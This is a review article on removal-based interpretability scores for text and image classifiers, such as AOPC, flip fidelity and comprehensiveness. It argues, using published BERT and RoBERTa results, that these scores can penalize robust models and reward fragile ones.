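# Interpretability scores that reward fragile models and penalize robust ones

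## How removal tests score explanations, and what adversarial robustness means

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A modern classifier of film reviews or photographs computes its answer from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that generate explanations, and scores that grade them. One family of scores uses removal tests, in which the tester hides the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. An explanation scores higher when the output changes more.

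When researchers use such a score to grade models, a model that keeps its answer after losing a few words or pixels gets a poor grade. Robustness, which engineers usually want, therefore counts against it. The dispute is over whether interpretability and robustness really conflict or the scores are flawed.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a number for its contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the network as a function F that turns n input numbers into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution for an input x is then a list of n numbers, one for each input number. Each gives that input number's contribution relative to a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information (for images, typically a black picture).

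The simplest method uses gradients: it measures how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients captures effects that the gradient at the input can miss. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input accounts for the entire change in output. Integrated gradients assigns the input the full 1, because its attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME runs the model on altered copies of one input and fits a simple model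 to the outputs.

These methods often rank the same words or pixels differently, so researchers need a way to grade them. The grade should measure faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A faithful explanation may not look sensible to a person. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a classifier might recognize cows by the grass around them, and an explanation that highlighted the grass would then be faithful.

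### The scores and their formulas

A removal score measures how a model's output changes as a tester removes or masks inputs in order of attributed importance. For text models, the inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Testers usually mask a token by replacing it with a placeholder that the model treats as an unknown word, though some delete the token instead. For a text of N tokens ranked by an attribution, p₀ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the intact text, pₖ is the probability of that same class after the tester masks the k most important tokens, and qₖ is its probability after the tester masks the k least important ones.

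Flip fidelity depends only on the predicted class. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, mask tokens from the most important downwards until the class changes. If text j has nⱼ tokens and its class first changes after cⱼ masks, then over K texts

flip fidelity = 1 − (1/K) Σⱼ cⱼ/nⱼ

and higher counts as better. A text whose class never changes gets the maximum penalty, cⱼ = nⱼ, however good the explanation. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, had earlier reported the same quantity the other way up, as the percentage of tokens to drop before the prediction changes. They called it infidelity, and there lower is better.

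The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, uses the probabilities. It began with images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided pictures into regions of nine by nine pixels, overwrote the regions with random pixels in order of importance, and averaged the fall in the classifier's output. The version for text in Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, goes through the tokens one at a time until none is left:

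AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ (p₀ − pₖ), for k = 1 to N

Samek and colleagues divide by the number of steps plus one because they count the untouched image as a step with a drop of zero. This choice is harmless within one study, but it makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In their original form both scores apply to a rationale, a set of words picked out as the reason for a prediction. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester removes the rationale, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else. For attributions, which grade every token, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens as successive rationales and averaged the results. Edin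 and colleagues use the token-by-token form:

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σₖ (p₀ − pₖ), higher is better

sufficiency = (1/N) Σₖ (p₀ − qₖ), lower is better

Comprehensiveness is AOPC with the most important tokens removed first, and sufficiency is AOPC with the least important removed first. Sufficiency tests whether the low-ranked tokens are dispensable. If they are, masking them should not change the output. Either score can be negative if the model grows more confident as tokens are removed.

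For images the usual pair is Deletion and Insertion, both from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. Let D(t) be the class probability once the tester has removed the most important fraction t of the pixels, and I(t) the probability once the tester has added that fraction to an uninformative canvas. Then

Deletion = ∫₀¹ D(t) dt, lower is better

Insertion = ∫₀¹ I(t) dt, higher is better

The original protocol already had to work around the robustness of good classifiers. For Deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues paint the pixels a constant value. They explain that blurring small regions would not work, because a good classifier usually fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. For Insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the picture, because the classifier might mistake a sharp-edged oval of pixels on a plain background for a balloon.

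*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight faithfulness criteria in a single notation, and its algebra shows that Deletion equals the starting probability minus the average drop. The starting probability is constant for one model and one input, so Deletion and AOPC rank explanations in the same order if both use the same removal steps. It varies between models, so the two scores can rank models differently. On Deletion, a model that starts at 0.60 and loses 0.10 on average beats one that starts at 0.95 and loses 0.30, while AOPC gives the opposite order.

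### Two models and four tokens

Suppose two binary classifiers, A and B, read the same four-token text. Each initially assigns a probability of 0.95 to its predicted class. The tester masks the tokens one at a time, starting with the most important.

| Tokens masked | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

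With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability falls below 0.5. Model A flips at the second mask, after half of its tokens, so its flip fidelity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Model B never flips and gets 0. The drops for A are 0.35, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, which average to an AOPC of 0.575. For B they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, which average to 0.20. (Samek and colleagues' averaging would give 0.46 and 0.16.) Deletion measures the area under the curve, which is 0.47 for A and 0.80 for B, and lower is better. A therefore does better than B on every score computed by removing the most important tokens first, though B is the steadier model.

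Sufficiency and Insertion keep the important tokens and drop the rest, so they need a second set of measurements, which the table does not contain. If the effects of the tokens added up, sufficiency would be 0.36 for A and 0.30 for B, and B would win narrowly. A steady model therefore loses on removal tests that treat a collapse as success, but not necessarily on others. The tests it loses on include AOPC and flip fidelity, the scores that researchers have used most often to compare text models.

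The example also doesn't prove that B is the better classifier. B's slow decline may come from redundancy, since a review that praises a film in several ways still reads as praise after losing one of them. But B also gives its class a probability of 0.55 when all the words have been removed, which can only be a default leaning. The scores penalize both redundancy and a default leaning, and don't distinguish between them.

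### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice in an image, and in text it is often a synonym or a misspelling. Crothers and colleagues show a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela that a classifier correctly files under world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" makes the classifier file it under business, although the meaning hardly changes. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep predicting correctly under such changes, and researchers measure it as accuracy on attacked inputs.

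Adversarial training is the standard way to get it. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. As an optimization problem, this means looking for the model parameters θ that minimize the worst loss within reach of an attacker:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum runs over all changes δ of size at most ε

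Here L is the training loss, y is the correct label and ε is the attacker's budget. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a deep network, so developers approximate it by taking a few steps that increase the loss. A model without such training is called a standard model.

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of five image networks. The standard ResNet-50 classified 76.15 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 0.35 percent of attacked ones. The adversarially trained version reached 36.11 percent on attacked images, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 56.25 percent. The other four networks showed the same pattern. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had a lower average confidence, 0.56 against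 0.89, which by itself changes Deletion and Insertion scores. ResNet-50 dates from the mid-2010s, so these figures are a poor guide to current image models. Even then, a training method that mixes clean and attacked images avoided the loss of accuracy, reaching 77.01 percent on ordinary images and 73.55 percent on attacked ones.

An attacker cannot add faint noise to text, because words are discrete. Adversarial training for text usually involves collecting successful attacks and adding them to the training data. Crothers and colleagues trained their robust text classifiers on half original and half attacked texts. "Adversarially trained" can therefore refer to rather different procedures, and a result about one may not apply to another.

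### Three things called robustness

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using "robustness" for two different properties. Adversarial robustness is one, and the other is removal robustness, which means keeping the prediction when someone masks or deletes parts of the input. Model B has removal robustness and model A does not. An adversarial change to an image can be a tiny shift spread over every pixel in one particular direction, while removal wipes out whole regions or words and leaves the rest unchanged, so a model could resist one kind of change but not the other. Samek and colleagues made this distinction in 2015. They explained that they filled regions with random values because they were looking for regions where any kind of change would probably destroy the prediction.

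The definitions also differ in that adversarial robustness concerns the correct answer, while removal robustness concerns only the model's previous answer. If "dreadful" is removed from "a dreadful film", there is no longer a correct answer, and still predicting a negative review with great confidence is not a strength. When the removal leaves the true class unchanged, the two notions overlap. Crothers and colleagues point out that masking then fits the definition of a simple adversarial attack, and in their Venezuelan example masking the word "vote" causes the same error as replacing it. Petsiuk and colleagues had similarly described the aim of Deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", but drew no conclusion about the classifier.

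The word has a further use, for the stability of the explanation itself. Here the question is whether the attribution stays the same when the input changes a little, whatever happens to the prediction. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, add small random noise δ to an input M times, compute the attribution E afresh each time, rescale it to sum to 1, and take

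R(x) = 1 − (1/M) Σᵢ D(E(x), E(x + δᵢ))

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie that is zero when they coincide. A value near 1 means a stable explanation. On a random forest that predicted malnutrition levels in Madagascar, the attribution method SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, scored 0.902 and LIME scored 0.700. The forest was the same in both cases, so the gap belongs to the explanation methods and has no bearing on the robustness of the model. Stability is no guarantee of faithfulness either, since a method that returned the same list of numbers for every input would score a perfect 1.

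Zafar and colleagues use "robust interpretability" in their title to mean something close to this. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers, then compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens in the two models' attributions. For integrated gradients on short film reviews, the overlap was 53 percent when the classifiers were built on BERT, a 2018 language model, although the two models agreed on the vast majority of predictions.

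### Ranking explanations and ranking models

Researchers use removal scores in two ways. In a within-model comparison, they hold the model fixed and ask which explanation method describes it best. DeYoung and colleagues did this with a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness, gradients 0.142, the model's attention weights 0.129, and a random ordering 0.058. All four scores come from one model, so any fragility it has affects them all, and the differences must come from the orderings. Few people object to this use in principle, but different scores can rank the methods differently. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the same classifier's attention weights scored better than its gradients, at 0.097 against 0.112. Shanklin and colleagues, who also take the model as given, prove that such reversals can occur even for a very simple model with four inputs,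 and conclude that the right criterion depends on what an explanation is for.

The disputed use of these scores is cross-model comparison, in which the explanation method stays fixed and the model changes. For example, a researcher applies integrated gradients to two classifiers and declares the one with the higher average score more interpretable. In an early precedent, Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as an image network trained, and suggested that the score might help judge networks, at least those of the same design. By 2024, Edin and colleagues had counted eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC across models, even though the best attainable value differs between models. DeYoung and colleagues had already seen part of the problem. They published the score of a random ordering next to every result because they recognized that the scores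 depend on the underlying model.

Results from Zafar and colleagues show why score differences between models are hard to interpret. On long film reviews, classifiers built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa had accuracies of 0.92 and 0.95. Using SHAP explanations, the tester had to drop 10 percent of the tokens to change BERT's prediction and 19 percent to change RoBERTa's, giving flip fidelities of 0.90 and 0.81. The more accurate model therefore looks less interpretable. With a random ordering, both models needed the same 58 percent, which suggests that the gap isn't due to a general resistance to missing words. Either RoBERTa spreads its reliance over more words, or SHAP is worse at finding the words that matter to it. The score does not show whether the difference comes from the model or the explanation.

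Two models can also score differently because of behavior that never appears on complete texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when words are missing and changes the model's output only in those cases. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on intact texts, stayed at 58.2. Both results are from the BERT era, but the scores are calculated the same way for newer models.

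There are four positions on using removal tests to compare models. Defenders hold that if a model's answer collapses when the inputs named by an explanation are removed, the explanation has captured what the model relies on, and the model should count as more interpretable. Critics hold that the scores measure sensitivity to masking, so a high score may be a sign of fragility. Others argue that robust models, especially adversarially trained ones, are easier to interpret, so a score that penalizes them ranks models backwards. A fourth group accepts that interpretability and robustness partly conflict, because some explanations are meant to help a person change a decision, as when a lender tells a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and these explanations work best when the decision is easy to change.

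## The case for ranking models by removal scores

Defenders of cross-model comparison argue that an explanation should tell someone checking a classifier what its answer depends on. If the answer depends on a few words and the explanation names them, the checker can judge whether those words are a sensible basis for it and guess what the classifier will do with other texts that contain them. If the answer depends a little on every word, even a perfectly faithful explanation is a long list of small numbers. The defenders therefore treat dependence on few inputs as a form of interpretability that belongs to the model, because no explanation method can shorten the list without leaving something out.

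In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) call interpretability "an intrinsic property of neural network models" and suppose that two models of similar design and accuracy can differ in it. They show two classifiers that both correctly label "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" as positive, but the explanation highlights "clever" for only one. DeYoung and colleagues also intended their benchmark for comparing models, though they declined to favor any one score. *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey, describes their two removal scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as widely adopted.

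For the same total drop in probability, AOPC is higher when the effect is concentrated in fewer words. Suppose masking all of a ten-word text lowers the probability by 0.60. If one word carries the whole effect, the drop is 0.60 at every step, and the AOPC is 0.60. If all ten words contribute equally, the drops climb from 0.06 to 0.60, and the AOPC is 0.33. But AOPC also depends on the size of the total drop. A model that loses 0.90 spread equally over ten words scores 0.495, while a model that loses 0.40 from a single word scores only 0.40. Normalized AOPC addresses this dependence.

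There is some evidence that people find it easier to predict a model with few inputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Both versions made the same predictions for typical apartments. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

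The same experiments also limit the argument. Participants did not follow the clear two-input model more closely than the opaque eight-input one, although following it would have improved their estimates. When the model overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also varied the number of inputs directly and computed no removal score, so their results support the premise that fewer inputs make a model easier to predict but do not show whether AOPC identifies such models.

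A recent version of the view puts prediction at the center. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that developers should train models so that explanations are valid from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They define a token's attribution as the fall in the model's raw score for an output when a mask replaces the token. For an attribution to count as faithful, it must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

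|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a fixed tolerance. The model must also have met such interventions in training. This condition requires a correct forecast, but it doesn't require a large change. Model B in the earlier four-token example lost only 0.05 when the tester masked its top token. An explanation that forecast a loss of 0.05 would pass, even though B's AOPC was just 0.20. The argument from checking and predicting therefore supports AOPC only to the extent that large drops and predictable drops go together.

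### Training a model to depend on fewer words

Researchers rank models by removal scores in three main kinds of work: training for interpretability, designing architectures that explain themselves, and robust training. Chen and Ji belong to the first kind. Their method, VMASK, inserts a layer between the words and the rest of the network. The layer learns a probability of letting each word in the vocabulary through, and blocks words at random accordingly during training. With X for the text, Z for what gets through and Y for the label, the training maximizes

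I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another and β sets the balance. The network should keep what it needs for the label and discard the rest.

Chen and Ji then deleted the five words that LIME ranked highest and measured the AOPC, in percentage points. For BERT on a set of short film reviews, VMASK raised the AOPC from 35.89 to 46.87, while accuracy went from 92.25 to 92.26 percent. This is good evidence for the defenders, since the score rose, as the training was meant to make it do, while the design stayed the same and accuracy almost the same. On a set of very short questions, the gains were small or absent.

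The same results give less support for comparing different architectures. On long film reviews, ordinary BERT scored 10.63 and an older convolutional network scored 14.47. On short reviews, BERT scored 35.89 and the convolutional network scored 16.50. Anyone using AOPC to decide which architecture was more interpretable would get opposite answers from the two sets of reviews. Chen and Ji avoided this problem by comparing each architecture only with its own VMASK version.

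### Yoo and Qi's A2T study

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) applied the same kind of score to robust training. Their attack, A2T, ranks the words of a text by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each word's numerical representation. It replaces words in that order with near-synonyms until the classifier misclassifies the text. Each replacement must keep the part of speech, and the attack uses a small language model to check that the meaning stays close to the original. The gradient ranking makes the attack fast. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler, an earlier attack that deletes each word in turn to find the important ones, took 17,268. A variant, A2T-MLM, uses BERT to generate the replacement words.

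Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa for one ordinary pass through the data and three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, they collected successful attacks, aiming for a number equal to 20 percent of the training set, and then trained on the original and adversarial texts with equal weight. To measure interpretability, they generated LIME explanations for 1,000 test examples from each of three sentiment datasets, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. They then computed AOPC over the first ten deletions (K = 10), dividing by K + 1 as Samek and colleagues do. The results are in percentage points and include a model trained with back-translation, which paraphrases texts by translating them into German and back.

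| Dataset | BERT, standard | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | BERT, back-translation | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 | 6.02 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 | 11.10 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

Yoo and Qi concluded that A2T training improves interpretability and suggested that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT". Critics have since interpreted the gap between the two models differently. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, so that the scores can be compared with adversarial robustness. The last four attacks come from other researchers.

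| Attack | BERT, standard | BERT, A2T | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 12.4 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 | 61.7 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 96.6 | 84.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 34.8 | 12.9 |

On IMDB, A2T training made BERT more resistant to all six attacks. It also raised accuracy from 93.97 to 94.49 percent and AOPC from 7.78 to 10.74. Robust training therefore does not always lower a removal score, possibly because replacing a word with a synonym keeps the evidence in the text, while deleting the word removes it. A classifier that has learned to treat "superb" and "excellent" alike should give the same answer when one replaces the other, but may still change its answer when the text contains neither.

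AOPC does not always rise, however. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, A2T-MLM training also made BERT more resistant to all six attacks, but AOPC fell from 33.43 to 32.17. Crothers and colleagues later found no consistent effect of adversarial training on fidelity scores. Several of Yoo and Qi's differences are also under one point, and the published scores include no measure of variation between training runs.

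The attack results don't support the idea that RoBERTa scored as low as 0.35 on IMDB because it was more adversarially robust than BERT. Standard RoBERTa was harder to fool than standard BERT under A2T and PSO, but easier to fool under the other four attacks. Yoo and Qi suspect that A2T-MLM, one of those four, sometimes changes what a text means, so that a model which correctly follows the new meaning counts as fooled. They think this may explain why RoBERTa, the more accurate model, looks weaker under that attack.

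Two details make the scores hard to interpret. First, the IMDB reviews average 268 words by Chen and Ji's count, so deleting ten words removes only about 4 percent of a typical review. A low score there may mean only that no small group of words decides the answer. Second, the back-translation model on Rotten Tomatoes had an AOPC of 0.39, against 33.43 for standard BERT, although the two models were almost equal in accuracy (85.65 against 85.40 percent) and vulnerability to A2T (19.2 against 20.9 percent). Because the models were otherwise so similar, researchers should check the measurement before treating such a large gap as a difference in interpretability.

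Other work on robust training uses different criteria. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness*, ask whether a model gives the same answer for the same reasons on an original text and its attacked version. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, attack the model's attention weights during training and count the weights as more interpretable when they correlate better with gradients. Neither criterion rewards a model for losing confidence when words are removed, so gains on them do not support AOPC.

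### Results from 2025

Yoo and Qi's figures are now out of date as a guide to language models, but researchers still use BERT and RoBERTa for classification that needs little compute, and still rank versions of them by removal scores. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a way to train RoBERTa on target attributions as well as labels. The targets combine LIME, integrated gradients and a new method, CAP, which masks words and uses a larger language model to estimate how likely the correct class still is, given the full list of classes. The training penalizes the squared distance between the targets and RoBERTa's own attributions.

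On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, comprehensiveness rose from 56.73 to 68.21 and sufficiency improved from 35.87 to 23.98. Accuracy rose from 70.29 to 84.97 percent on attacked texts and from 92.63 to 93.51 percent on ordinary texts. Robustness and removal scores improved together, as they had for Yoo and Qi's BERT on IMDB. But the attacks insert or swap in keywords from a confusable category, and the keyword lists came from CAP, the method that also supplied part of the training signal. The test may therefore favor this training over others. The removal scores also divide each drop by the starting probability, so they are not comparable with Yoo and Qi's.

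Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, changed the architecture instead. In an ordinary network, each layer computes weighted sums and adds constants. They removed the constants and scaled down each sum when the input aligned poorly with the weights, with an exponent B controlling how strongly. The contributions of the tokens then add up exactly to the model's output and serve as its built-in explanation. On three datasets, these explanations scored on average 14.63 points higher on comprehensiveness than the best result from any standard explanation method on ordinary BERT. Accuracy fell by at most about 1 point on two of the datasets and by 4.21 points on IMDB.

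The defenders have some support from tests that don't remove any text. Five annotators rated explanations for 50 texts and found the new model's easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning. Wang and colleagues also joined passages from different classes and measured how much of each class's attribution fell on the passage from that class. The new model did best on two of the three datasets and came slightly behind one standard method on IMDB.

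When both models are explained with the same method, their ranking depends on which method is used. With LIME explanations on IMDB, the new model beat ordinary BERT on comprehensiveness by 70.05 to 51.45. With Shapley sampling, a method related to SHAP, ordinary BERT won by 58.29 to 35.95. A defender can reply that users will get the new model together with its built-in explanation, and that this pair scored highest of all, at 75.33. That is a fair reason to prefer the pair, but it doesn't show that interpretability belongs to the model alone.

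The study also found a drawback to depending on few inputs. Higher values of B concentrate the attributions on fewer tokens. In a hate speech dataset, 49 percent of the test posts containing the word "black" had the toxic label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53 percent of them. The new model predicted it for 57 percent at the B used in the main comparison and 74 percent at a higher B. Wang and colleagues argue that their explanations make shortcuts like this reliance on one word easier to spot and can help developers reduce them, but they left that work for later.

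## The case that these scores measure fragility

Critics of cross-model comparison argue that masking important words until a classifier changes its answer is what an attacker does, provided that the true class stays the same. Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling what these scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against treating it as interpretability when comparing models.

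Measuring flip fidelity is very similar to running an adversarial attack. TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two common attacks, rank the words of a text by importance and alter the top-ranked ones first. Flip fidelity does the same, but with a placeholder instead of a synonym or a misspelling. Engineers call a classifier more robust when TextFooler has to alter more words to change its prediction, yet its flip fidelity falls when more words have to be masked to change that prediction.

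Masking damages a text more visibly than swapping in a synonym does, but recognized attacks often change the meaning too. For *TCAB*, a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to label 5,581 attacked texts. Their labels matched the originals in about 81 percent of the toxicity cases but only about half of the sentiment cases. One attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". So the argument is strongest for tasks where losing words rarely changes the right answer.

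### How robustness caps flip fidelity

The conflict follows directly from the formula. Suppose a text has n tokens, and the classifier keeps its answer whichever k of them (or fewer) the tester masks. The answer cannot change before mask number k + 1, so for that text

flip fidelity ≤ 1 − (k + 1)/n

This bound does not depend on the attribution, so no explanation can score above it. With n = 20 and k = 4, the maximum score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The maximum is 0.95 if a single mask can change the class and 0.50 if no nine masks can change it, while a text whose class never changes scores 0.

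If masking some set of five tokens changes the answer in the example, an ideal explanation ranks those five first and scores exactly 0.75, the limit. A fragile classifier's answer can change when one particular token is masked. A mediocre explanation that ranks this token fourth scores 0.80 if the answer changes at the fourth mask, which is higher than the ideal explanation scores for the more robust classifier.

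The survey *Towards Transparent AI* presents the share of tokens removed before the model's answer changes as a standard measure. It treats a large share as a sign that the explanation is "less focused on the truly influential evidence". That is one possible cause, but a large share can also mean that removing a short list of tokens could not have changed the answer, whichever tokens were chosen.

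When the model stays fixed, the bound is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts the predictions that change when tokens are removed, but uses the counts to compare types of explanation. It removes the same number of tokens for each type and includes a random baseline.

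### Harmless comments

Crothers and colleagues tested the argument on eight classifiers from Asthana and colleagues' benchmark, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. One dataset contains short passages from film reviews (SST-2), and another contains tweets about climate change labeled positive, negative or neutral. The other two contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and from news sites (Civil Comments), which the classifiers label toxic or non-toxic. Crothers and colleagues used integrated gradients to compute flip fidelity for 200 texts per classifier.

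The table gives their results in percent. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes. The last column is flip fidelity divided by the share of texts that flipped, which gives the average score for those texts alone.

| Dataset | Model | Macro F1 | Flip fidelity | Never flipped | Fidelity where the class flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 | 76 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 71 |
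| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 | 84 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 33 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 | 84 |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 86 |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 83 |

Their main evidence is the Wikipedia result. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT's flip fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's because RoBERTa's answer never changed on 86 percent of the comments, and each of those comments scored 0.

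About 91 percent of the comments in this dataset are non-toxic. Removing an insult or threat from a toxic comment can make it harmless, but deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. "Thanks for fixing the date" becomes shorter or more garbled, not abusive. Exceptions, such as deleting "not" from "you are not an idiot", are rare. A good classifier should therefore never flip on most of this dataset, and flip fidelity gives it the lowest possible score for that.

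This makes BERT's higher score look worse. If the 200 comments had the usual mix, at least four in five of them were harmless comments on which BERT changed its answer, presumably from non-toxic to toxic in most cases. The last column of the table reverses the order of the two models. On the comments where each model flipped, RoBERTa needed only about 16 percent of the tokens masked, while BERT needed about 67 percent. This comparison isn't fair either, because the models flipped on different comments. But RoBERTa flipped on 14 percent of the comments, not far above the 9 percent that are toxic, so many of its flips may be on toxic comments that lost their insults. In that case, RoBERTa would be doing what the defenders of these scores ask for, and scoring lower because it kept its answer on most harmless comments.

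Crothers and colleagues interpret RoBERTa's low score as arguably a sign of resilience against attack, but this holds only for attacks by masking. Across the whole benchmark, Asthana and colleagues' attacks fooled RoBERTa 66 percent of the time and BERT 63 percent. RoBERTa may also answer "non-toxic" whenever the input contains little evidence, which is a sensible default for this task but different from resisting an adversary.

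*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) had found the same asymmetry with comprehensiveness, using Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted every personal attack. Comments without an attack had nothing to highlight, so removing the highlighted words removed almost nothing, and comprehensiveness was close to 0. For "makes sense. have a good one." it was exactly 0. In work on fairness, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) makes a similar distinction between the classes. It argues that a classifier's prediction for a non-toxic comment should stay the same under most swaps of one identity term for another, but that a toxic comment's toxicity may depend on which group it attacks.

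*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of hate speech classifiers on Hindi, Telugu and English posts, has the same problem. Its annotators marked no evidence words in posts without hate speech, which make up about two thirds of the Hindi data, but its comprehensiveness formula masks the five top-ranked tokens regardless of class. Telugu posts average only 6.46 words, so masking five tokens can remove most of a post.

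### What adversarial training did to the scores

If these scores penalize robustness, we might expect adversarial training to lower them. But Yoo and Qi had found that AOPC mostly rose, and Crothers and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and four attacks. The TextFooler and Genetic attacks substitute words, while DeepWordBug and HotFlip mainly alter characters. The next table gives flip fidelity on unattacked texts, with ranges covering the four attacks.

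| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

The results differ by task, though Crothers and colleagues saw no consistent effect. All 16 scores on the two toxicity datasets rose, most of them steeply. On the two sentiment datasets, no score moved by more than 4 points, which could be sampling noise with 200 texts.

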